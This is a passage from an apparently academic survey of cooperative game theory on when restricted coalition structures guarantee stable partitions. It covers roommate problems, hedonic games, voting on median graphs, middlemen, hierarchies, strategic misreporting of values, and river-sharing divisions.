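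A family of coalitions can guarantee a stable partition without guaranteeing that it is the only one. Pápai (2000) proved in *Unique Stability in Simple Coalition Formation Games* that, when nobody is indifferent between two coalitions, a family guarantees a unique stable partition for every set of preferences if and only if it is "single-lapping". This means that no two of its coalitions share more than one member, and that whenever several of its coalitions form a cycle of overlaps, they all share the same member.

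For pairs, the property means that the graph of possible pairs contains no cycle. Two sellers, A and B, and two buyers, C and D, violate it. Suppose A likes C best, C likes B best, B likes D best and D likes A best. Matching A with C and B with D is stable because both sellers get their first choice, and matching A with D and B with C is stable because both buyers do.

On a line of three players where all connected coalitions can form, single-lapping fails as well, because {1,2} and {1,2,3} share two members. Suppose players 1 and 3 like {1,2,3} best, player 2 prefers {1,2} to {1,2,3}, and all players rank their other possible groups lower. Then both {1,2,3} and the partition into {1,2} and {3} are stable.

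### Preferences that prevent cycles

The results on families hold for any preferences. One can instead leave more coalitions available and ask which preferences produce stability. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) does this and shows that neither of two natural restrictions on preferences is enough. The first is that players care only about a group's size, and the second is that they value a group by adding up fixed values for its other members. The three students meet the second restriction if each values their first choice at 2 and their second at 1.

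The top-coalition property guarantees a stable partition. It requires that every set of players contain a coalition that each of its members likes at least as much as any other coalition available within the set. To build the partition, such a coalition forms among all the players, then another among those who remain, and so on. Members of the first coalition cannot gain by leaving. Members of the second could gain only by joining someone from the first, who would not gain from the move, and the same reasoning covers the later coalitions.

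Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer used this argument in 1988 for partnerships that share output equally. All members of the partnership with the highest output per head prefer it to any other they could join. The three students have no top coalition, because no two of them are each other's first choice.

The property is not necessary, since the market with two stable matchings also has no seller and buyer who are each other's first choice. Inal (2019), in *The existence of a unique core partition in coalition formation games*, showed that a related condition gives a unique stable partition for any family of permitted coalitions, so arguments of this kind can work even when some groups cannot form.

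Iehlé (2007), in *The core-partition of a hedonic game*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a hedonic game to have a partition in the core. Some members of each coalition are chosen as its key players. A collection of coalitions is then balanced if its coalitions can be given nonnegative weights so that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions where that player is key sum to 1. The game meets the condition if key players can be chosen so that, for every balanced collection, some partition of the players leaves each player at least as well off as in the worst coalition in the collection that contains that player.

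To see why this condition is necessary, take a stable partition. For each coalition, let the key players be the members who like their group in the partition at least as much as that coalition. Every coalition has at least one key player, since otherwise it would block the partition. In any collection that is balanced in this sense, each player is a key player of some coalition, and so likes their own group at least as much as that coalition. The stable partition therefore meets the requirement.

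Suppose students 1 and 2 are each other's first choice and student 3 would like to live with either. The partition {1,2} and {3} is stable, but the three pairs, each with weight 1/2, are balanced in the ordinary sense, and no partition gives everyone a roommate. Using key players avoids this problem, because student 3 is a key player only when alone, so every relevant collection must include {3}. Iehlé's condition explains why a game has a stable partition, but the easiest way to find suitable key players is often to start from a known stable partition.

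### Rules for sharing output

Preferences over groups often come from a rule for sharing what the groups produce. In *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, Pycia (2012) asked which of these rules lead to a stable partition whatever the groups produce.

In an example from Pycia's 2010 version of the paper, firms f and g can each hire worker 1, worker 2 or both. The coalitions {f,1,2} and {f,1} produce 27 each, {f,2} produces 25 and {g,1,2} produces 43. Other coalitions produce at most 1. Under Nash bargaining, the members choose the shares that maximise the product of their utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives shares in proportion to the utility each member would get from the whole output. The table lists the shares in the order the members appear.

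| Coalition | Equal shares | Nash bargaining | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f,1,2} | 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 | 11.6, 3.9, 11.6 | 9.4, 10.0, 7.5 |
| {f,1} | 13.5, 13.5 | 20.2, 6.7 | 13.1, 13.9 |
| {f,2} | 12.5, 12.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 13.9, 11.1 |
| {g,1,2} | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | 18.4, 6.1, 18.4 | 18.6, 13.0, 11.4 |
| Stable partition | {g,1,2}, {f} | {f,1}, {g}, {2} | None |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the students' cycle occurs again. Firm f and worker 1 block {g,1,2}, firm f and worker 2 block {f,1}, and firm g and both workers block {f,2}.

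Pycia traced the difference to pairwise alignment. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two players rank the coalitions they share, other than the grand coalition, in the same order. For instance, a firm prefers employing a worker alone to employing that worker with a colleague if and only if the worker also prefers being employed alone. Equal sharing and Nash bargaining always produce aligned preferences.

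By the theorem, when the range of possible preferences is wide, a stable partition exists for every set of preferences in that range if and only if all of them are pairwise aligned. For a single set of preferences, alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient. The preferences behind the last column of the table are aligned, yet no stable partition exists. If {f,1,2} produces 39 and {g,1,2} produces 36 instead, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives firm f more with both workers than with worker 1 alone but gives worker 1 less, so alignment fails. The partition {f,1,2} and {g} is still stable. However, a sharing rule that violates alignment for some outputs cannot guarantee a stable partition for all outputs.

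The theorem also needs a rich enough family of coalitions. This condition holds, for example, when every group can form, or in markets with several firms that can each hire at least two workers but not all of them. Roommate problems are excluded because two different pairs never have two members in common, so alignment holds trivially and cannot prevent a cycle.

The example of the three students shows how larger groups help rule out cycles. Suppose there are other students too, and the three could also share a larger flat, T = {1,2,3}. Since preferences can vary widely, student 2 could rank T between {1,2} and {2,3} while the rankings of the pairs stay the same. By alignment, student 1 then also prefers T to {1,2}, and student 3 also prefers {2,3} to T. Student 3 prefers {1,3} to {2,3}, and therefore to T, so by alignment student 1 also prefers {1,3} to T. Student 1 therefore prefers {1,3}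 to {1,2}, which contradicts their original ranking, so the cycle is impossible if alignment always holds.

### Voting

In a vote, the whole group chooses one alternative and does not split up. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Every alternative loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. Here too, one can restrict either which majorities can form or which preferences voters can have.

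Demange (2024) took the second approach. Each voter has a characteristic, such as a position on the left–right scale or an address in a road network, represented by a point on a graph. Preferences are intermediate if any voter on a shortest path between two others agrees with them whenever they agree with each other. The graph must be a median graph, which means that for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. Trees and rectangular street grids are median graphs, but a triangle is not.

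Under these conditions a stable alternative exists whichever coalitions can win a vote, provided that adding members never makes a winning coalition lose and that two disjoint coalitions never both win. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The points where people would prefer a to b form a convex set, one that contains every shortest path between its points. The same is true for the other two comparisons. Any two winning coalitions share a voter, so any two of these sets share a point. In a median graph, if every two of several convex sets overlap, they all share a point. Someone at that point would prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is impossible. The same argument excludes longer cycles.

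Condorcet's voters cannot be placed on a line so that their preferences are intermediate. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer a to b but voter 2 does not, so voter 2 cannot be between them, and similar disagreements rule out putting either of the others in the middle. Intermediate preferences guarantee a stable result under every voting rule of this kind, but a particular vote may well have a stable result without them.

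### When a stable partition exists but is hard to find

Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, studied how long it takes to find stable partitions when only the connected groups of a graph can form. They noted that the number of steps in Demange's method grows moderately with the number of connected coalitions, so the method is fast on a line but not on a large star.

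On a star, finding a stable partition is NP-hard even if every player regards each other player as either a friend or an enemy. Suppose a player gains 1 from each friend in their group but loses more from one enemy than all possible friends could make up for. Suppose also that the hub and every outer player are friends, while some outer players are enemies of one another. Nobody will stay in a group with an enemy, so the hub's group consists of the hub and outer players who are all friends. If a larger set of mutual friends exists among the outer players, its members and the hub block, since each of them would have more friends. Finding a stable partition therefore requires finding the largest set of mutual friends, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

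In a superadditive game with money, Demange's formula quickly gives a stable payoff on the same star. Without money, a stable partition is still guaranteed to exist, but there may be no practical way to find one.

Individual stability is a weaker condition that is easier to satisfy. It requires that no player can gain by moving to another group whose members all accept the move, or by leaving to be alone. Igarashi and Elkind proved that an individually stable partition exists on every graph without cycles, and that an algorithm can find one with a number of comparisons that grows at most like n⁴. The algorithm works up from the bottom of the tree. Each player chooses between staying alone and joining a group below that would accept them, and players directly below the resulting group may then join if its members agree. On graphs with cycles, an individually stable partition may not exist.

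If players can join a group without its consent, a stable partition may not exist even when there are only three players on a line. In Igarashi and Elkind's example, a left, a centre and a right party can form coalitions only if they are adjacent. The centre wants to govern with the left, the right wants to join any group that includes the centre, and the left would rather be alone than in a coalition with the right. The partition into {left, centre} and {right} is both core stable and individually stable, because the left would refuse to admit the right. If the left could not refuse, the right would join, the left would leave, and the centre would follow the left, which would bring back the original partition.

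### When other groups matter

Sometimes a player's payoff depends on how the players outside its coalition are grouped. Suppose three countries have a clean-air treaty that is worth 3 to each. A country that leaves gets 4 if the other two keep the treaty and 1 if it collapses. Whether the treaty is stable depends on what each country expects to happen if it leaves.

Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, mostly assume that when a coalition blocks, the groups its members leave break up into single players and all other groups stay as they are. Under this assumption the treaty is stable. If the abandoned players stay together instead, any one country blocks it. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz distinguished these two assumptions in 1983.

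Bonifacio and colleagues let only certain coalitions form and showed when outside effects can be ignored. If every player cares first about their own group and only then about how the others are arranged, a partition is stable against the formation of any one new group exactly when it would be stable without outside effects. This holds whether expectations are optimistic or pessimistic. The conditions found for hedonic games, including the top-coalition property and pairwise alignment, then carry over, as does the guarantee for trees. The result does not cover the treaty, because a country that leaves would care more about what the others do than about its own membership.

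When there are outside effects, stability also depends on whether the players who leave may form several groups at once. In one example, five players are divided into {1,3}, {2,4} and {5}. Players 1 to 4 would all prefer {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}. But players 1 and 2 do not want to pair up if 3 and 4 are left single, and players 3 and 4 do not want to pair up if 1 and 2 are left single. So no new pair forms on its own, although all four players would gain if {1,2} and {3,4} formed at the same time.

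The three researchers also found a condition that works without any limit on the outside effects. All players must have the same set of favourite partitions and disagree enough about their order. Those partitions are then the only ones that no set of players can block, even by forming several groups. If players care first about their own group, the condition can hold only when everybody has the same single favourite partition. For such players, the link to games without outside effects is much more useful.

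*On the Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Externalities* (Currarini, 2003) extends the subject to organisations with a chain of command. A small example shows why trees may not guarantee a nonempty core when there are externalities, even if players can pay each other. Four players, numbered in order along a line, compete for a prize of 1. A pair wins it against single opponents, two opposing pairs have an even chance, and all four together can share it. If players expect those they leave behind to break up, {1,2} and {3,4} each expect to win 1 by leaving. Together they demand 2, so the core is empty. If players expect the others to stay together wherever they are still connected, each of these pairs can count on only 1/2. Any three connected players still win the whole prize by leaving the fourth, so players 1 and 4 get nothing, and the only stable division is (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

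## Who gains when a coalition is ruled out

Ruling out the pair {1,3} in the three-player majority game gives the whole prize to player 2, the player in the middle. If a three-player game with transferable utility had a non-empty core before the ban, and the ban leaves v(N) unchanged, then every newly stable division gives player 2 more than any old one did. Only {1,3} can have blocked a newly stable payoff vector y before the ban, so y₁ + y₃ < v({1,3}) and player 2 gets more than v(N) − v({1,3}). No division in the old core gave player 2 more than that amount.

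### Disadvantageous middlemen

*Barriers to trade and disadvantageous middlemen* (Kalai, Postlewaite and Roberts, 1978) showed that, without money, a middle player through whom others must deal can end up worse off than if everyone could deal directly. The same thing happens in a small barter example, where three traders cannot pay each other and must choose one of four deals. Anyone outside the deal gets 0.

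| Deal | Who has to agree | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | All three | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If every pair can form, only A is stable. Traders 1 and 3 would leave B for C, traders 1 and 2 would leave C for D, and all three would leave D for A. Nobody can block A, because trader 1 is part of every other deal and does worse in each.

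Now suppose traders 1 and 3 can deal only through trader 2. A is still stable, but B becomes stable too, because trader 3 prefers B to A, and trader 2 would gain nothing from D and lose by approving C. Trader 2 therefore gets either 2, as before, or only 1. Previously, traders 1 and 3 could leave B for C, which made B unstable and so protected trader 2, even though C would have left trader 2 with nothing.

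With money, it takes more than three players for a middleman to lose in this way. Suppose a broker, player 5, and four clients earn 6 together. The coalitions {1,2,5} and {2,3,5} are worth 4 each, {1,3,4,5} is worth 5 and {2,4} is worth 2. Any other coalition is worth as much as the most valuable of these that it contains, or 0 if it contains none. In a stable division x, each coalition gets at least its worth. Adding these conditions for {1,2,5}, {2,3,5} and {2,4}, and twice the condition for {1,3,4,5}, gives 3x(N) + x₅ ≥ 20. Since x(N) = 6, the broker gets at least 2. If the clients can deal only through the broker, {2,4} cannot form, and (2, 1, 2, 0, 1) is stable. The broker's possible payoffs then range from 1 to 6 instead of from 2 to 4.

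These examples keep the worth of N fixed. Demange (2006), in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, notes that when players split into separate groups, dropping a coalition removes an option as well as a threat, so the old and new cores are not comparable. In the four-worker example, {1,2} earns 5, {2,3} earns 6 and {3,4} earns 4. In the core, player 2 gets between 2 and 5, and player 3 between 1 and 4. If {1,2} cannot form, the best split pairs players 2 and 3, and players 1 and 4 get nothing. Since player 3 could still earn 4 with player 4, player 3 now gets at least 4 and player 2 at most 2. The ban hurts players 1, 2 and 4, even though player 4 was not in the banned pair, and player 3 gains.

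A middleman's position is also weak if buyers and sellers can trade without one. Atay, Bahel and Solymosi (2021) studied markets where a buyer and a seller can trade directly or use a middleman, who makes the trade cheaper and can serve several pairs. The core of such a market is never empty, and it always includes payoff vectors that give every middleman nothing.

In *Inequality and network structure*, Kets, Iyengar and colleagues (2011) let a group leave only if all its members are directly linked to one another. If a group of m players earns m², three players on a triangle share 9, and none of them can get more than 5 because the other two could leave and earn 4. On a line, the middle player can get 7 because the two end players cannot leave together. But having many links does not guarantee a high payoff. Suppose a hub has three neighbours, each with one further partner, and that a single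 player earns 1, a linked pair earns 3 and all seven players earn 12. Each neighbour and their partner must get at least 3 between them, which leaves at most 3 for the hub, while a neighbour can get 4. In the most unequal stable division, the hub has the most links but gets 1, the lowest payoff. The paper gives a seven-player example with the same payoffs.

In the model of Kets and colleagues, the important number is how many players have no links among themselves, because such players cannot object together. Some people who profit from this have arranged it deliberately. They mention plantation owners in Hawaii who hired workers with different native languages to make it hard for the workers to organise.

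### Hierarchy as a way to limit objections

A whole group can also gain by limiting who may object. *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* uses this to explain why hierarchies are so common. A group can coordinate efficiently only if its subgroups agree as well as its individual members. If every subgroup can object, there may be no agreement they all accept, even when cooperation is profitable. In a hierarchy, only teams, the connected coalitions of a tree, can block an agreement, so every superadditive game has a stable payoff.

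Letting any other group S block would destroy the guarantee of a nonempty core. Since S is not connected, the tree contains a path between two members of S, a and b, whose inner players are all outside S. Any two of the coalitions S, the path without b, and the path without a overlap, but no player belongs to all three. By Demange's test, such a triple destroys the guarantee. For example, the guarantee fails if two managers may leave together without their director.

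In an undirected network, any cycle removes the guarantee of a non-empty core, so when all colleagues in a workplace can team up with one another, too many groups can block an allocation. A hierarchy is a network without cycles that has someone at the top, and the tree payoff rule favours that person.

This shows what a hierarchy can achieve, but not that firms adopted hierarchies for this reason. Firms also run projects across departments, which create cycles. Many firms seem to survive this, perhaps because the actual worths of their coalitions allow a stable payoff.

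The argument also assumes that a team's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Spillovers* (Currarini, 2007) found that hierarchies still guarantee stability when cooperation by some harms others, but that some cooperative outcomes that are stable without a hierarchy are not stable within one. When cooperation benefits outsiders, every outcome that is stable without a hierarchy is also stable within one, but hierarchies do not always guarantee stability.

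### Gaining by misreporting

The core assumes that coalitions block whenever they can gain by it. But a player whose consent a coalition needs might prefer to withhold it, or to lie about what the coalition is worth. Demange examined when players gain by doing so. In this model, each player places a value on belonging to each coalition, and a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' values. A coalition can manipulate the core if its members, by misstating their values, can stabilize an outcome that they all prefer to every outcome in the true core.

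If the family is strongly balanced, no feasible coalition T can do this. T can get at most what it adds to the total, p(N) − p(N without T). If T got more, the other players would have less than p(N without T), and some feasible coalition among them would block. That coalition's worth does not depend on what T's members say, so lying cannot raise the limit. Demange proved that, in such a family, some payoff vector in the true core already gives T this maximum.

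In other families of coalitions, a single player can gain. Suppose {2,3} and {2,4} are worth 0.5 each, {1,3,4} is worth 0.7 and N is worth 1. Player 1 adds 0.5 to the total but gets at most 0.3 in the core, because {1,3,4} limits player 2 to 0.3, and players 3 and 4 then need at least 0.2 each to satisfy {2,3} and {2,4}. If player 1 reports a value for {1,3,4} that is 0.2 lower, the coalition's worth falls to 0.5 and the payoff vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is in the core.

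The theorem does not cover coalitions that cannot form. On the line 1–2–3 where {1,2} is worth 0.8, {2,3} is worth 0.9 and N is worth 1, players 1 and 3 get at most 0.3 between them. If each understates the value of working with player 2, so that both pairs appear to be worth 0.5, the split (0.5, 0, 0.5) is stable. Neither player gains by lying alone, because player 1's lie raises only player 3's limit, and vice versa. They have to agree to lie, but they do not need to form a coalition or pay each other. A ban on joint action by players 1 and 3 therefore protects player 2 only if it also prevents this kind of collusion.

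Lying is harder to prevent when a rule selects one core vector. If the rule gives player 1 a payoff of 0.05 in the same game, where the core allows up to 0.1, player 1 can claim to earn 0.09 alone, and the rule must then give player 1 at least that. Demange showed that some player can always gain by such a claim unless the core contains only one payoff vector. In a two-sided market, though, always choosing the core vector that is best for the buyers gives every buyer a reason to be truthful, but not the sellers.

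### Sharing a river

*Sharing a river* (Ambec and Sprumont, 2002) studies how users along a river should divide its water and what they should pay each other. Users who are not neighbours cannot cooperate alone, because anyone between them would take the water that the upstream user lets through. Only coalitions of consecutive users are therefore feasible.

Suppose three users along a river are numbered from the source down. Three units of water enter the river at user 1, one enters at user 2 and none at user 3. The table shows what each unit is worth to each user. Units beyond those in the table are each worth less than 1 but more than 0.

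| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Second unit | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Third unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Alone, users 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 6 and 0. Users 1 and 2 earn 15 together by using two units each. Users 2 and 3 earn 9 together by sending their only unit to user 3. All three earn 24 together if user 3 gets two units and the others get one each.

In the core, no consecutive group gets less than it could earn with the water it controls. User 1 can still get anything from 7 to 15, user 2 from 6 to 17 and user 3 from 0 to 9. Because these ranges are so wide, Ambec and Sprumont added an upper limit, under which no group may get more than it could earn if nobody else used the river. The lower limit reflects the legal doctrine that a state may do as it likes with water on its territory, and the upper limit reflects the opposite doctrine, that a state may not spoil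 the river for those downstream.

Together these limits leave one division. User 1 must get at least 7 and, since no water comes from further up, at most 7. Similarly, users 1 and 2 together must get exactly 15. This gives (7, 8, 9), which satisfies all the other limits too. With any number of users, the first k together must get exactly their worth, so each user gets what they add to the worth of the users upstream. This is the marginal vector for the order from source to mouth. In the example, user 3 gets 14 from the water and pays 5, of which user 1 receives 3 and user 2 receives 2.

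User 2 gains because users 1 and 3 cannot cooperate alone. If a pipeline connected them, they could earn 18 by themselves with user 1's three units. User 2 could then get at most 6, the same as alone, and users 1 and 3 would block (7, 8, 9).

The division gives user 3 the whole gain from joining the other two and leaves user 1 no better off than without a treaty, which makes the treaty fragile in a drought. User 1 receives 3 for releasing two units, exactly what those units are worth when three are available. If only two units arrive, user 1 gives up a benefit of 6 by releasing both, for the same payment of 3. Under the core division at the other extreme, (15, 9, 0), user 1 receives 11 for them and would keep to the treaty.

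The restriction to neighbours also depends on users always wanting more water. Suppose user 2 could use at most three units. If user 1 let all three units through, user 2 would take two and the last would reach user 3, who values it at 9, so users 1 and 3 could earn more together than apart. What a group can earn would then also depend on whether the users outside it cooperate with one another. Ambec and Ehlers (2006) found in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries* that the same division is still the only compromise between the two doctrines if outsiders do not cooperate at all.

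### Laboratory evidence

*How Communication Links Influence Coalition Bargaining* (Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn, 2003) reports an experiment in which three people negotiated over which coalition to form, while the experimenters varied who could communicate with whom. The restrictions strongly affected the outcomes, and players with weak alternatives tended to benefit from a more constrained structure. This agrees with the core insofar as ruling out a pair can make an ordinary player indispensable. The outcomes did not always follow the theory, partly because players tended to make offers privately, so competing offers did not push payoffs as far as the core assumes.

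Later experiments also found that the form of communication matters, not just whether a link exists. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016), in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, compared committees whose members could send public messages, send private messages or not communicate at all. Public messages led to more agreements that included everyone, and private messages to more agreements among a bare majority. The core cannot represent this difference, because a pair either can form or cannot.

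Diermeier, Swaab and colleagues (2008) found that restricting communication channels undermined trust between bargainers and made outcomes less efficient. This casts doubt on comparisons that keep v(N) fixed. A fall in v(N) can empty the core, as in the majority game.

The core fits the evidence better in trading networks. In the experiment in Choi, Galeotti and Goyal's *Trading in Networks*, intermediaries posted prices for passing goods on. The best predictor of prices and of the division of the surplus was whether an intermediary was critical, meaning that every route from seller to buyer ran through them. The same distinction matters for the core of the supply chain with two distributors, who get nothing because each is replaceable. But the paper's theory concerns posted prices, so the experiment is not a direct test of the core.

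### Where the restrictions come from

The most serious objection to this literature is that it takes the feasible family as given. Assuming that certain groups cannot form may amount to assuming the stability the model is supposed to explain. In the majority game, (0, 1, 0) is stable only because players 1 and 3 cannot make a deal, yet they have the strongest reasons to find a way to make one. Subordinates in a hierarchy have similarly strong reasons to form a forbidden coalition when the core allows unlimited payments to their superiors.

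Physical limits are the best reason to rule out a coalition. An upstream user cannot send river water to someone downstream past a neighbour who wants it, even if the two agree. Enough money would remove this limit, since a pipeline could bypass the neighbour, but it would be expensive.

Legal limits are weaker, because people can break the law. Suppose players 1 and 3 can form a secret cartel but expect to pay a fine of f, so that their pair is worth 1 − f. The allocation (0, 1, 0) gives them nothing, so it is stable only if f is at least 1, the whole prize. With any smaller fine the core is empty, as if there were no ban. Treating a prohibited coalition as one that cannot form is therefore a good approximation only when the expected penalty is large compared with what the coalition could gain.

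Another reply is to let the players choose their links. A player considering a new link must then predict the resulting division, and the core gives no prediction if the link would make it empty. The Myerson value assigns a division to every network. In the majority game it gives the middle player of a line 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, and on a triangle it gives everyone 1/3. Players 1 and 3 would therefore each gain 1/6 by linking, and they will do so if the link costs each of them less than that. Player 2 could pay them to stay apart, but would then no longer keep everything.

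*A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) shows that when people can form and cut links as they like, there may be no stable network that is also efficient. *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) gives a more encouraging result for trees. Its players form links to trade, to earn fees as go-betweens and to avoid paying such fees to others, and the resulting network is a star. Since a star is a tree, it guarantees a stable payoff in every superadditive game. But the players divide each gain by a fixed rule, so the model does not show that players who expect to bargain within the core would also build a star.

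The result also depends on how people make contact. In *Making Friends Meet* (Siedlarek 2022), a common neighbour can introduce two people, which makes their new link cheaper, but the neighbour loses some of the fees earned as their intermediary. When people use these introductions, stable networks tend to contain some clusters of mutual acquaintances. Even a cluster of three is a cycle, which removes the guarantee.
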